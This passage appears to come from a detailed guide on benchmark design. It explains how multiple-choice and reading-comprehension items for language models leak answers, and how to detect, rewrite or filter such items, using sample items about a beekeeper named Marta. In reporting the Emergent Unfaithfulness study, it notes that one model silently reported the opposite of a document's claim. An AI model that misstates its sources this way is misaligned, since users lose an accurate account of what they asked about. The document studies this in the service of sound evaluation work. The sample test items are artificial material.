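Changing the suspected cue is a better check. One item asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine from the options alone because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong. This is only one item, but the answer changed as expected if Gemini was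 looking for the odd one out.

### Testing whether a model guessed the question

BenchMarker, software that Balepur and colleagues released in February 2026, uses guessed questions to sort items automatically. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer from the options alone and then guess what the question was. Another model compares each guess with the real question and counts it as a match if the two mean the same thing, or if someone who knew the answer to the guessed question could probably answer the real one. BenchMarker flags an item as having a shortcut only if most of the three models answer correctly but guess a question that doesn't match.

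The rule reflects Balepur and colleagues' view that working out the missing question from the options is less troubling than picking the odd one out. Counting every correct choices-only answer as a flaw would treat both strategies the same. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models solved 83% of the items from the options alone, but BenchMarker flagged only 6%.

To choose a model for comparing the questions, Balepur and colleagues collected human judgments on 271 items. GPT-5's judgments matched these 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61, clearly better than the 64% agreement from calling every item sound. Two people who judged the same 50 items agreed only slightly more often, 84% of the time.

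These figures measure how well GPT-5 can tell whether two questions match, not how many flagged items contain a shortcut. Lucky guesses also produce flags. BenchMarker flagged 23% of the items it checked in Social IQa, a set of three-option questions about everyday social situations (the paper's introduction gives 21%). If three models picked at random, at least two would be right on 26% of the items, and they would seldom guess the question. Luck alone could therefore account for a figure like 23%, even if the options were rotated. Flagged items need a human reader, who can look for the cue and try changing it.

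The rule can also miss memorised items. A model trained on an item may reproduce both the answer and the question, and BenchMarker then doesn't flag the item as a shortcut. The software has a separate web search for leaked items, but its results matched human judgments only 71% of the time.

Balepur and colleagues also gave the complete questions to ten models and compared their accuracy on different groups of items.

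| Items | All questions pooled | Average over 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved from the options alone | 84.5% | 81.2% |
| Not solved from the options alone | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| Flagged as shortcuts | 77% | 73% |
| Not flagged | 77% | 77% |

Models did much better on items that could be solved from the options alone. For flagged items, this advantage disappeared, and by the benchmark average it reversed slightly. Balepur and colleagues say this supports their view that choices-only accuracy overstates the problem of shortcuts.

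However, this comparison is not entirely fair, because the "not flagged" items include those whose questions the models guessed, and these are probably among the easiest. A better comparison is with items the models couldn't solve from the options alone. Flagged items were 3 to 8 points easier than those, so shortcuts may still raise scores a little. Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of the ten models.

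BenchMarker's rule is too lenient for items about a passage, since a model that guesses the question still hasn't read the text. For these items, it is more useful to add the parts one at a time, starting with the options, so an editor can tell which part to revise first. If a model reliably finds the answer from the options alone, the problem is probably in the options. If it also needs the question, the likelier causes are general knowledge and the wording of the question.

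### Same options, different answer

Finding a giveaway shows what a model can do when part of the item is missing. To find out what it does with the complete item, researchers use *contrast sets*, small collections of items changed in ways that should alter the right answer, like the premises Srikanth and Rudinger edited.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a contrast set of 820 questions by changing the question and keeping the options. The questions come in pairs that share two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", and each option is the answer to one question in the pair. A model that uses only the options can therefore do no better than chance over the whole set.

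Balepur and Rudinger searched six existing sets of commonsense questions for pairs in which the correct answer to each question meant nearly the same as a wrong option in the other. They then kept only the two correct answers as the options for both questions. Reusing existing questions avoids the artifacts that new ones might introduce. Three annotators found the resulting wrong options more plausible than those from random pairings.

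Twelve models kept nearly the same ranking on the contrast set as on the original questions. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that no model ranked high mainly because of cues in the options, even though many could beat chance using the options alone.

The result is better evidence for the rankings than for the scores. If all twelve models relied on the options to about the same extent, they would all score lower on the contrast set but keep the same ranking. The models are also old. Counting the pairs in which a model gets both questions right would be more informative. A model that always picks the same option gets exactly one question right in every pair, and a model that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time.

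### Changing what the passage says

The same method works for reading tests if the editor changes the passage and leaves the question and options alone. Here is a new version of Marta's story.

> Marta Oliveira kept nine beehives behind the old railway station. In her first winter there, thieves took four of them. The next November she wrapped the other five hives in straw so that they looked like haystacks, and all five were still there in spring.

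The question is still why Marta wrapped her hives in straw. The options need one adjustment, because the new answer has to be available with both versions of the passage:

- A) To feed the bees
- B) To hide them from thieves
- C) To protect the bees from the cold during the winter months
- D) To amuse her neighbour

The answer is C with the original passage and B with the new one. General knowledge and option length favour C in both versions, so only the passage gives a reason to switch to B.

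| Original passage | New passage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| C | B | The passage determines the answer |
| C | C | The model relies on knowledge or the options, or doesn't accept the new passage |
| B | B | Something else favours B, such as the order of the options |
| C | A or D | The new passage may be unclear |

If the model answers C both times, the editor can shorten C and run the question again. If the model then switches to B, that suggests the length of C was part of the reason it chose C. If it still answers C, it is more likely to be relying on information about straw and bees from its training data.

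Someone who hasn't seen the original should check the new version. When Srikanth and Rudinger edited premises, a second person labelled each new pair without knowing the old or intended label, and agreed well with the intended labels (a kappa of 0.78). They also ran a simple program that looks only at words and short phrases. It got only 16% of the edited pairs right, so the edits hadn't introduced an obvious verbal clue. The same check matters here, since a model could choose B just because "thieves" appears in both the option and the passage. Mentioning both thieves and frost in each version would make it harder to answer by matching words.

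Elazar and colleagues replaced the passage with an unrelated one, which requires no editing and makes "no answer" the correct response to a reading question. They checked 50 such swaps in each of three reading datasets, and the original answer was no longer right in at least 98% of them. But this is an easier test, because an unrelated passage is easy to spot.

Switching from C to B shows that the passage can determine the model's answer, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on the original passage when it answered C. The model may have started from common sense and found nothing in the text to contradict it. That is good enough for most purposes, since people who ask a model about a document mainly want it to notice when the document says something unexpected.

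### A test with invented names and numbers

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made this kind of change on a large scale. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in the articles and questions with invented ones, and did this ten times for each article. The replacements followed rules that kept the text coherent. For example, the invented numbers of dead and injured had to add up to the total number of casualties.

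Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, but 15 people had to correct almost half of the questions and answers. The process took about 200 hours.

The researchers tested nine models. This table shows five of them.

| Model | Accuracy with real facts | Accuracy with invented facts | Errors with invented facts that repeat the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 2.0% |
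| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 3.2% |

The last column covers questions that require some reasoning and whose answers changed with the invented facts. Across the nine models, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the errors on those questions repeated the real answer. Claude got 92.3% of all the questions right with the invented facts, which is strong evidence that it can find answers in a document it couldn't have memorised.

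Familiarity still helped. On reasoning questions with changed answers, every model did significantly worse with the invented facts, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Claude lost only 3.4 points overall, but its error rate rose by 78%. Tighidet and colleagues don't know the cause. When the invented facts left the right answer unchanged, only three of the nine models did significantly worse.

The low rate of repeated answers is partly due to the design. The questions use invented names too, so a model would have to recognise the Apollo programme under another name to give the real answer from memory. If the questions still named Apollo and only the dates had changed, the model would be much more likely to answer from memory.

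The researchers came closer to this by replacing only some of the facts. Accuracy fell as the share of invented facts rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. A half-invented document contradicts what a model learned about a familiar subject, while a fully invented one covers an unfamiliar subject. The recovery suggests that contradiction lowers accuracy more than unfamiliarity does.

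Wu and colleagues edited Wikipedia passages but kept the right answer the same, so a model that ignored the passage would do equally well on every version. Such edits can show that a model depends on familiar text, but only edits that change the right answer can show that it follows the new text.

### When a model has reason to distrust the passage

A model may read an altered passage correctly and still treat it as false. This may have happened with some of LastingBench's rewritten documents. If a passage says that water boils at 50 °C at sea level and a model answers "100 °C", the model may have missed the number, or it may have read the number and treated it as wrong.

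*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one central claim. Models tended to accept one version of the claim and reject the other. Both documents presented their version as the finding of a large study, so the false one didn't look less reliable. The researchers asked 22 models to summarise the documents and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a separate note of disagreement.

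Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported 99.0% of the claims it accepted and 66.7% of those it rejected. Since the documents were otherwise the same, the 32.3-point gap can't be due to difficult prose. On moral, political and unsettled scientific questions, where models hold no firm belief, there was almost no gap.

The way a model fails can also help show whether it used the passage. Claude declined to summarize false health claims, social stereotypes and similar material in 46.6% of cases. This suggests it had read the material, since it presumably had to notice a claim to object to it. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, reported the opposite of the document's claim in 46.9% of cases without saying that it had done so. In a multiple-choice test, such an answer would look the same as one from a model that had ignored the passage.

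The problem also affects question answering. Zahraei and colleagues asked for a one-sentence answer from each document and averaged the results over 19 versions of open models. The gap between accepted and rejected claims was 30.6 points on the sensitive topics, 9.5 on facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on subjects without firm beliefs. The 9.5-point gap is the most relevant to a reading test that changes ordinary facts.

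Telling a model to report only what the document says does not reliably make it do so. The instruction raised faithfulness on claims the models rejected by a median of 8.8 points across 15 models, but lowered it for five of them. It also banned comments, so models that had reported a claim and added a separate disclaimer could no longer add the disclaimer. Even with the instruction, Claude was more than 20 points less faithful to claims it rejected than to claims it accepted.

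Sometimes a model is right to depart from the passage. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish a request to summarise what a document claims from a question such as "should I drink bleach?", where correcting the document is appropriate. "At what temperature does water boil?" is ambiguous, because the person asking may want the true answer. But if the question is "According to the passage, at what temperature does water boil?" and the passage gives a different temperature, a model that answers "100 °C" is wrong, even though water does boil at 100 °C.

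An even better test changes facts that the model could not have learned in training, such as what happened to Marta's hives. A tester can also change well-known facts as well as these. If the model's answers reflect new facts about Marta but not a new boiling point for water, it can evidently use a passage, and the likely problem is that it relies on its training instead when the two conflict. If its answers reflect neither change, it is probably not using the passage much.

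Disbelief is still a problem for some users. A lawyer who asks about an unusual contract clause needs to know what it says, however implausible it seems. But a model that reads the clause and rejects it needs a different remedy from one that fails to find it.

### From edited items to a whole score

Altered passages can also show whether a model was using the passage on items it got right both with and without it. Full-input and no-passage accuracy can't show this for the 490 items that the invented model A got right in both conditions.

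A researcher could pick 100 at random from the 490 items that model A got right both with and without the passage, and edit their passages so that the right answer changes. Suppose A gives the new answer to 80 of them. The passage then appears to determine A's answer to about 80% of the 490 items, or 392, with a margin of about 39 either way. Adding the 330 items that A got right only with the passage gives 722 of its 820 correct answers, or 88%.

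If A had followed only 20 of the 100 edits, the total would be 428, or 52%. No-passage accuracy would be 55% in both cases. A benchmark can therefore have the same flaw whether the model nearly always uses the passage or often doesn't.

The estimate depends on the quality of the edits. An unclear or implausible edit makes the model seem to use the passage less than it does, while an edit that puts the new answer in a prominent sentence makes it seem to use the passage more. Lucky guesses can also raise the figure, so the researcher should run the edited items without their passages to see how often the model still picks the new answer. Giving the edited items to a few people would also help. If they follow only 90 of the 100 edits, some of A's misses are probably due to bad edits.

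## Writing questions that need the passage

Altering finished items to find out how models answer them is slow work. Writers can avoid much of it by making sure that each item needs its passage from the start. They should work in this order:

1. Choose or write a passage whose answers nobody could know beforehand.
2. Ask what this passage says, not what is generally true.
3. Write distractors that someone who hasn't read the passage would find as believable as the key.
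4. Compare all the questions about the passage, and remove any wording that gives away another answer.
5. Try the questions without the passage, and rewrite the ones that people or models can answer.

The order matters because a later step often can't fix an earlier mistake. For example, if the answer to a question is that straw keeps things warm, people will already know it, whichever distractors the writer chooses.

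### Choosing the passage

The British Council's *Guidelines for Writers of Reading and Use of English Tests* (2006) require writers to avoid well-known novels and any text whose content a textbook covers in detail, so that the questions test understanding rather than knowledge. A language model has probably read the novels and the textbooks, so the people testing it need material that is invented, unpublished or newer than its training data. Even new material can repeat facts the model already knows. A model could answer a question about whether cold kills bees without the passage, even if the passage came from a beekeeping article published tomorrow.

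A familiar topic is not a problem in itself. In *How to Create Valid Reading Comprehension Tests to Measure Improvement*, Oshima (2025) took seven passages for Japanese university students from a simplified book about climate change, partly because students of any gender or field of study would know the topic. That is fair to the students, but some could answer a question about the causes of climate change from what they learned at school. Oshima tried the questions on 30 students, but the method's five steps don't include testing the questions without the passages. The students' limited English may have made guessing harder, as it seems to on other tests for language learners.

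A writer can make the passage necessary and still be fair to everyone by putting unfamiliar events in a familiar setting. Most people know what a beehive is, but they would have to read the passage to learn what happened to the nine hives behind Marta's railway station.

Unexpected events help too. The passage that made the most difference in Liang's study was a story about "smile cards". In the story, the cards go to people who have been helped, though a reader would expect them to go to the helpers. Pupils averaged 4.3 out of 5 with the story and 2.1 without it. Liang suggests that the odd plot was responsible, which is plausible, but one story isn't enough to establish it. If every passage contained a surprise, a model could learn to pick the least likely answer.

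### Asking about this passage

Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, recommends sets of questions about a shared text and sketches one about a family planning a trip from Ankara to Istanbul. Its questions include how far apart the cities are and what the weather in Istanbul is like at that time of year, both of which anyone with an atlas could answer. The sketch is only meant to show how a set is structured, but it illustrates how easily a writer can ask about a passage's subject instead of the passage itself. A question about which day the father in the passage has to be back at work would require the text.

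Main-idea questions are easier to answer without the passage than some other types. In Pyrczak's 1974 study, 64 of 71 students beat chance on them without the passages. According to Liang, Pyrczak doubted that background knowledge was the reason, because most of the distractors seemed to be true statements. Writing true distractors may therefore not be enough to make a question depend on the passage. If one option is broad enough to cover the subject of a whole passage and the others are details, the broad one is a good guess.

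Vocabulary questions have a different weakness, because a student who already knows the word may not need the passage. In 1976 Pyrczak took 32 questions about the meaning of a word in context from published reading tests and removed the context. Liang reports that most of the questions did not depend on the context, except in the Davis Reading Test. Pyrczak worried that such questions might only measure whether students already knew the word. In one of Liang's questions, for example, students choose a word that could replace "suspicious" from "meaningful", "doubtful", "thoughtful" and "powerful".

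Researchers have also compared factual questions, whose answers the passage states, with inferential questions, whose answers the reader has to work out. In 1980 Duffelmeyer had 80 children from eight grades answer questions without the passages, and judged that about 67% of the factual questions depended on the passage, compared with about 50% of the inferential ones. Each grade had only about ten children and its own passages, so the judgment on any single question is unreliable. Tian found the same pattern in 2006 with 93 university students and two English exams. The three questions that depended least on the passage were all about vocabulary.

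Liang's results for 17 factual and 13 inferential questions are more complicated:

| Question type | Right without the passage | Right with the passage | Difference | Average of Tuinman's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 49% | 76% | 27 points | 0.45 |
| Inferential | 44% | 57% | 13 points | 0.28 |

The inferential questions look slightly better when judged only by the scores without the passage, but much worse on Tuinman's index, which Liang preferred. Pupils didn't find these questions easier to guess, but they found them hard to answer even with the passage, which also lowers the index. The result is therefore weak evidence that inferential questions can be answered without the passage.

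The evidence against particular kinds of inferential question is better. Liang counted main-idea and vocabulary questions as inferential, and four of the five questions in the exam that depended least on the passage were of these kinds. The least dependent, with an index of 0.03, asked for the meaning of "sparking".

Writers can keep vocabulary and main-idea questions if they change the answer options. In a vocabulary question, the wrong options can be other real meanings of the same word. Marta's neighbour asks whether she can *spare* him some straw. "Spare" can mean both "give" and "show mercy to", so a reader can't answer the question with a dictionary alone. In a main-idea question, the options can be rival conclusions of the same breadth, such as that straw helped the bees, harmed them or made no difference.

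### The cost of asking only for details

The easiest way to make a test depend on its passages is to ask about obscure details. Nobody can guess how many hives Marta wrapped, but a reader can find the number by scanning the passage, without understanding why she wrapped them or whether it worked. A test made entirely of such questions would measure little more than the ability to find a sentence.

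An editor can produce a test like this by accident. Suppose the editors of Liang's exam deleted every question whose index was below the average of 0.37. They would keep 11 of the 17 factual questions but only 3 of the 13 inferential ones. The test would look better judged by the index alone, but the share of inferential questions would fall from 43% to 21%.

Avoiding trivial content has long been a standard rule among item-writing experts, and Haladyna complains that facts are "notoriously over tested". A sensible precaution is to decide how many questions of each type a test should have before trying any out. If a main-idea question is then easy to guess, the writer has to replace it with a better main-idea question rather than one about a number.

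Inferential questions can depend on the passage as much as factual ones if the reader has to combine details found only there. If the story said only that Marta had nine colonies and lost four, the reader would have to find and combine both facts to work out how many were left. This inference is very simple, but a writer can use the same method for questions about motives, causes and changes of mind.

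### Distractors and the standard rules

*A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) compiles 31 rules by comparing 27 textbooks on testing with 27 studies and reviews. The rules rest partly on agreement among textbook authors, not only on experiments. Many are about clear writing or layout. The most relevant ones here require options to have about equal length, similar content and matching grammar, and forbid absurd options and options that repeat words from the question.

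For Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues (2006), in *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions*, four reviewers checked 2,770 questions from nursing exams in Hong Kong against 19 rules. They found that 46% of the questions broke at least one. Nine of the 19 rules concern clues that could help someone answer without the necessary knowledge:

| Rule | What a guesser can do if the writer breaks it | Questions that broke it |
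|---|---|---|
| Make every distractor plausible | Rule out the silly ones | 6.6% |
| Keep options similar in length and detail | Pick the longest | 4.8% |
| Avoid logical cues | Pick the only drug when the question asks for a drug | 4.6% |
| Don't repeat words from the stem in the key | Match the words | 4.0% |
| Avoid "all of the above" | Pick it after recognising two correct options | 1.8% |
| Avoid words like "always" and "never" | Rule out the options that contain them | 1.7% |
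| Avoid combinations such as "1 and 3 only" | Rule out every combination that includes a wrong part | 0.3% |
| Make every option fit the stem grammatically | Rule out the ones that don't | 0.3% |
| Don't reuse parts of the key in the distractors | Pick the option that shares most with the others | 0.2% |

Most of the other rules prevent confusion. The most common flaw was unclear wording, which is more likely to make a good student lose a mark than to help a guesser. About three quarters of the flawed questions broke only one rule, so a short edit would have fixed many of them.

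A question can follow all of these rules and still not need its passage. Both lists are for tests in general, and in a nursing exam, students who know the subject are supposed to get the answer right. Tarrant and colleagues want distractors to be plausible to people who don't know the material. In a reading test, distractors also have to be plausible to people who know the subject but haven't read the passage, such as a beekeeper answering questions about a passage on bees.

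The rules also cover only one question at a time, so they can't catch patterns across a whole test, such as a key that is one word longer than the distractors in 60% of the questions.

Writers can check each distractor by trying to imagine a sensible passage that would make it correct. If they can't, people who haven't read the real passage will probably rule that option out. Details from the passage that don't answer the question also make good distractors, because readers then can't find the correct answer just by matching words. Haladyna and colleagues suggest basing distractors on students' typical errors, which for a reading test means likely misreadings.

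Adding more options is not a good substitute. According to Haladyna, three are enough, because fourth and fifth options are usually so implausible that nobody picks them. Using three options instead of four raises the chance level from 25% to 33%, but an absurd fourth option wouldn't have made guessing any harder in practice.

### Keeping the questions apart

Writers for the British Council have to make sure that no answer depends on another and that no two questions have similar answers. This is difficult when the text is short, because they also have to write at least five questions for each task. Haladyna and colleagues also have a rule that questions should be independent of each other, but it isn't among the 19 that Tarrant and colleagues used. A reviewer using only those 19 rules could approve every question in a set without noticing that one gives away the answer to another.

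Question stems often give answers away by assuming facts from the passage. "Why did the neighbour change his mind?" reveals that he changed it, and "How many hives did Marta wrap in straw?" reveals what she wrapped them in. A colleague who hasn't read the passage can find such leaks by reading the whole set of questions and writing down what seems to happen in the passage. If this account includes the answer to a question, the writer needs to reword whichever question revealed it. A model can do this too if given all the questions in one prompt.

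Where this proves impossible, the writer can use more passages with fewer questions each.

### Trying the questions without the passage

The British Council's guidelines require writers to check carefully that no question can be answered without the passage, but don't explain how. Writers can't check this by rereading their own questions, because they can't forget the passage.

Scherich and Hanna showed how a test developer could do it in 1977, when they studied the Nelson Reading Skills Test. As Liang describes it, their booklet had one part with passages and another with questions whose passages they had removed. They calculated Tuinman's index for each question and used it to find the weak ones. Many of these were hard rather than easy to guess, so the two scores are more useful side by side:

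| Score without the passage | Score with the passage | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | High | Keep the question |
| High | High | Look for the giveaway and rewrite |
| Near chance | Near chance | Make the question clearer, or accept that it is too hard for this group |
| High | Much lower | Check the answer key, then check whether the passage is misleading |

Liang's design is a good model for a pretest with people. The test had two forms, and the questions that had passages in one form had none in the other. Each pupil answered 15 questions with passages and 15 different ones without. In a small trial beforehand, four students got full marks on a section and said they had already practised the questions, so Liang mixed questions from two years' exams in each section. Liang also asked pupils whether they had seen each set before and left out the answers of those who had. Asking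 a language model whether it has seen a question is not enough to check for contamination.

For a model benchmark, the writer can follow the procedure for running models without the passage, and repeat it after each round of rewriting. It is worth keeping one model out of these rounds for a final test, because after several revisions the only clues left in the questions may be ones the other models miss.

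### Letting the model write its own answer

Another way to avoid bad options is to ask the question without any options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) propose a method they call *answer matching* in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A model sees only the question and writes an answer, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same thing as a reference answer.

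To show why it is needed, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. On MMMU-Pro, it was right 51% of the time without seeing the question or the image, whereas guessing among the ten options would give 10%. The 51% may be somewhat too high, because MMMU-Pro presents its questions both as text and as screenshots, and the researchers pooled the two versions. If one version of a question was in the training data and the other in the test data, the model could have memorised the answer.

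On other benchmarks, however, adding distractors seems to have made the correct answer easier to spot. The same method scored 39% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors to bring the number to ten. After correcting for guessing, the scores are 19% and 34%, though the two benchmarks don't contain exactly the same questions.

Answer matching depends on a marker that agrees with people. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They first used a set of mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers:

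| Way of marking | Agreement with the correct marks |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Small Qwen3 model compares the answer with a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with a reference | 0.98 |

A small model given the reference answer marked responses far better than a very large model without it. On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond with answers in ordinary language, the best markers agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This evaluation cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider.

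Models scored much lower when they had to write their own answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, their scores fell by more than 20%. Not all of that drop comes from losing clues in the answer options. A model that miscalculates may try again when its result isn't among the options, which is a legitimate use of them.

Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. For example, "Which of these is true of bees?" has no single answer. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had one correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share about science and mathematics. They didn't test whether a model could get credit for a vague answer or a list of guesses.

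Written answers remove the clues in the options, but the model can still use what it already knows, which is the more serious limitation for a reading test. GPT-4o got 41% of HotpotQA's questions right when it wrote its own answers without any documents. Human test-takers have also beaten chance on open-ended questions without the passage. Someone who has never heard of Marta will write that she used straw to keep her bees warm, and any fair marker will accept that answer.

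Answer matching is therefore a good replacement for step 3 of the procedure, but writers still need the other four steps. They should also give the marker some wrong answers to reject. The British Council already requires answer keys for its human markers to include predictable mistakes. If Marta had wrapped her hives to hide them from thieves, for example, the marker would need to know that "to protect them" is too vague to count.

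### Rewriting the question about Marta

The original question was why Marta wrapped her hives in straw. The options were to feed the bees, to sweeten the honey, to protect the bees from the cold during the winter months, and to amuse her neighbour.

The quickest repair is to shorten the key to "To keep out the cold", so that it no longer stands out by its length. Then the distractors need to be things that people might really use straw for:

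- A) To keep out the cold
- B) To keep out the mice
- C) To keep out the rain

This version breaks none of the rules in the table of clues, but most people would still choose A without reading the story. The remaining problem is the question, which asks about something that is true of straw in general. A question about the neighbour avoids this:

What did Marta's neighbour ask her for?

- A) A jar of honey
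- B) An empty hive
- C) Some straw

People who haven't read the story will probably choose honey, so the passage is now necessary. But a reader can find the answer by looking for the word "asked". The question should require some understanding, and for that the story needs more than one thing that might have helped the bees:

> Marta Oliveira kept nine beehives behind the old railway station. In her first winter there, she fed the bees syrup and put up a fence against the wind, but frost killed four of the colonies. The next November she mended the fence, fed the other five colonies again and wrapped their hives in straw. All five lived until spring. Her neighbour, who had laughed at her in November, asked whether she could spare him two bales.

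What did Marta's neighbour come to believe had helped the bees?

- A) The fence
- B) The straw
- C) The syrup

The answer is B, but the reader has to infer it from the story by realising that the bales are straw, and that a man who laughed in November and wants some in spring has changed his mind. All three options are sensible ways to help bees through the winter, and all three words are in the passage, so matching words doesn't help.

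The stem still contains a clue. "Come to believe" suggests that the answer surprised the neighbour, and straw is probably the most surprising of the three options. "What did Marta's neighbour think had helped the bees?" is safer. The question about how many hives Marta wrapped in straw also needs replacing, since it would draw attention to B. "How many colonies were alive in spring?" can replace it without mentioning straw.

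Next, two or three people should answer the question with the passage to check that no other option is defensible. Several models should then answer it without the passage, with the options in every order. If the models choose straw much more than a third of the time, they may just associate straw with keeping bees warm.

In that case, the writer can make a second version in which the neighbour asks for two fence posts instead of two bales. The question and options stay the same, but the answer is now A. A careful reader will get both versions right, while a model that always chooses straw will get only one.

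## Repairing and auditing an existing benchmark

A benchmark may already have thousands of items and years of published scores when its owner learns that models can answer many of the items without the passages. The owner can remove those items, rewrite them, or keep them and report their scores separately. Removal can discard sound items along with flawed ones and makes the remaining scores hard to interpret, though it looks like the simplest option.

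### How many sound items a filter removes

Suppose three models guess blindly at a five-option item that has no giveaway. If their guesses are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. A filter that drops an item when any model gets it right will therefore drop 49% of such items. If the filter drops an item only when all three models get it right, it will lose 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

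The table's last column shows how many flawed items each rule catches, assuming the flaw lets each model answer correctly 80% of the time.

| Drop an item if | Sound items lost, 4 options | Sound items lost, 5 options | Sound items lost, 6 options | Flawed items caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model is right | 58% | 49% | 42% | 99% |
| At least two models are right | 16% | 10% | 7% | 90% |
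| All three models are right | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 51% |

Requiring two correct answers is a reasonable compromise. The actual share of sound items removed also depends on how similar the models are. If all three always made the same guess, every rule would remove 20% of sound five-option items.

Filtering also lowers the score of any model used to choose which items to remove. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 five-option items, none of them flawed, and a model might find the answer in the passage 40% of the time. The rest of the time, it gives the same answer as it would without the passage, which is right one time in five. The model scores 52% with the passages and gets 200 items right without them. If the owner removes those 200, its score falls by 12 points to 40%, because whenever it fails to find the answer in the remaining items, it repeats a guess already known to be wrong.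 A model that never used the passages would fall from 20% to zero.

### What B-Clean removed

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean, which works as follows:

1. Run every model in the comparison without the images.
2. Remove each item that at least one of them answers correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed items and any public training questions, and remove whatever else it can answer.
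4. Run the models with the images on the items that remain.

The comparison of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro left out the optional third step. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, the three models answered 456, 468 and 335 of the 1,042 items correctly without the images. B-Clean removed 802 items and kept 240.

The chance level on MicroVQA is 22%, not the 20% implied by Asadi and colleagues' description of it as a five-option test. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives a random baseline of 22.0%, and some of its examples have only four options. If every item has four or five, about three fifths have five. Using 22% to correct for guessing slightly lowers estimates of how much models can do without the images. GPT-5.1's corrected mirage score becomes 0.55 instead of 0.57.

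With that mix of options, three models guessing at random would cause B-Clean to remove about 52% of the items even if every item were sound. It actually removed 77%, so luck alone can't explain the result, but it could explain many of the removals. The three models gave 1,259 correct answers across 802 items. At most 457 of those items can have been answered correctly by more than one model, so B-Clean removed at least 345 because only one model answered them correctly. A rule that required correct answers from at least two models would have removed between 229 and 457 items.

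Images helped on many of the removed items. GPT-5.1 got about 641 items right with the images on the full benchmark, and 37 of those were among the 240 that B-Clean kept, so it got about 604 of the removed items right. It could answer only 456 of the removed items without the image, so it must have missed at least 148 without the image and got them right with it. It may have got some of these right by luck. Still, B-Clean discarded at least four times as many such items as it kept, because one of the Gemini models had answered them without the image.

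### Why a filtered score can fall below chance

GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the 240 remaining items. Blind guessing on 240 items would usually score between about 17% and 27%, so 15.4% is probably not just bad luck.

The filter favours items whose wording points to a wrong option, because a model that follows the misleading clue gets them wrong without the image. This could explain why the score is below 22%. But repeated wrong guesses, as in the example above, would also push the score below 22%, even on items with neutral wording.

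Running a model that took no part in the filtering on the 240 items, without the images, could show why GPT-5.1 scored so low. If the new model also scores well below 22%, the wording probably misleads models in general. If it scores about 22%, GPT-5.1's low score more likely comes from its own repeated guesses. The two Gemini models scored 22.1% and 23.2% on the remaining items with the images, but they had also helped choose those items, so their scores don't show which explanation is right.

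Chance level is therefore a poor baseline for a model on items it helped to select. Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores aren't absolute measures of ability and shouldn't be compared with the scores of models left out of the filtering. An excluded model would have an unfair advantage, because the filtering did not remove its lucky guesses.

### A filter that requires agreement

*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) used a more cautious rule. The benchmark has 1,604 questions about 24 long, invented case files, such as police investigations and financial frauds. Three models tried to answer each question without the file and were allowed to abstain. A question was dropped only if at least two models answered it correctly. This removed 190 questions, or 12%.

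The single-answer multiple-choice questions have six options, so blind guessing would remove about 7% of the sound ones under this rule, compared with 42% under B-Clean's. Many of the other questions ask for a number, a sequence of events or a written answer, where luck matters less. Another reason RECON lost so few questions is that its cases are invented, which makes general knowledge less useful than it is for microscopy.

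A model that is allowed to abstain may decline to answer a question it could have guessed from a clue, which would hide the flaw. This probably didn't hide many flaws here, since the three models abstained on only 15% to 20% of the remaining questions. Their accuracy on those questions without the files was at most 5.7%, but Moharir and colleagues point out that this figure is biased downward, because the same three models had been used to select which questions to drop.

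### Filtering against one model doesn't protect against the next

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested whether a filter built with one model works for other models, using 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. Ovcharov hid the question rather than a passage, so models saw only the options.

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each item eight times with the options in random order, and Ovcharov removed the items that the model got right at least five times. That left 8,128 items. This table shows how often models picked the correct option on those items without seeing the question.

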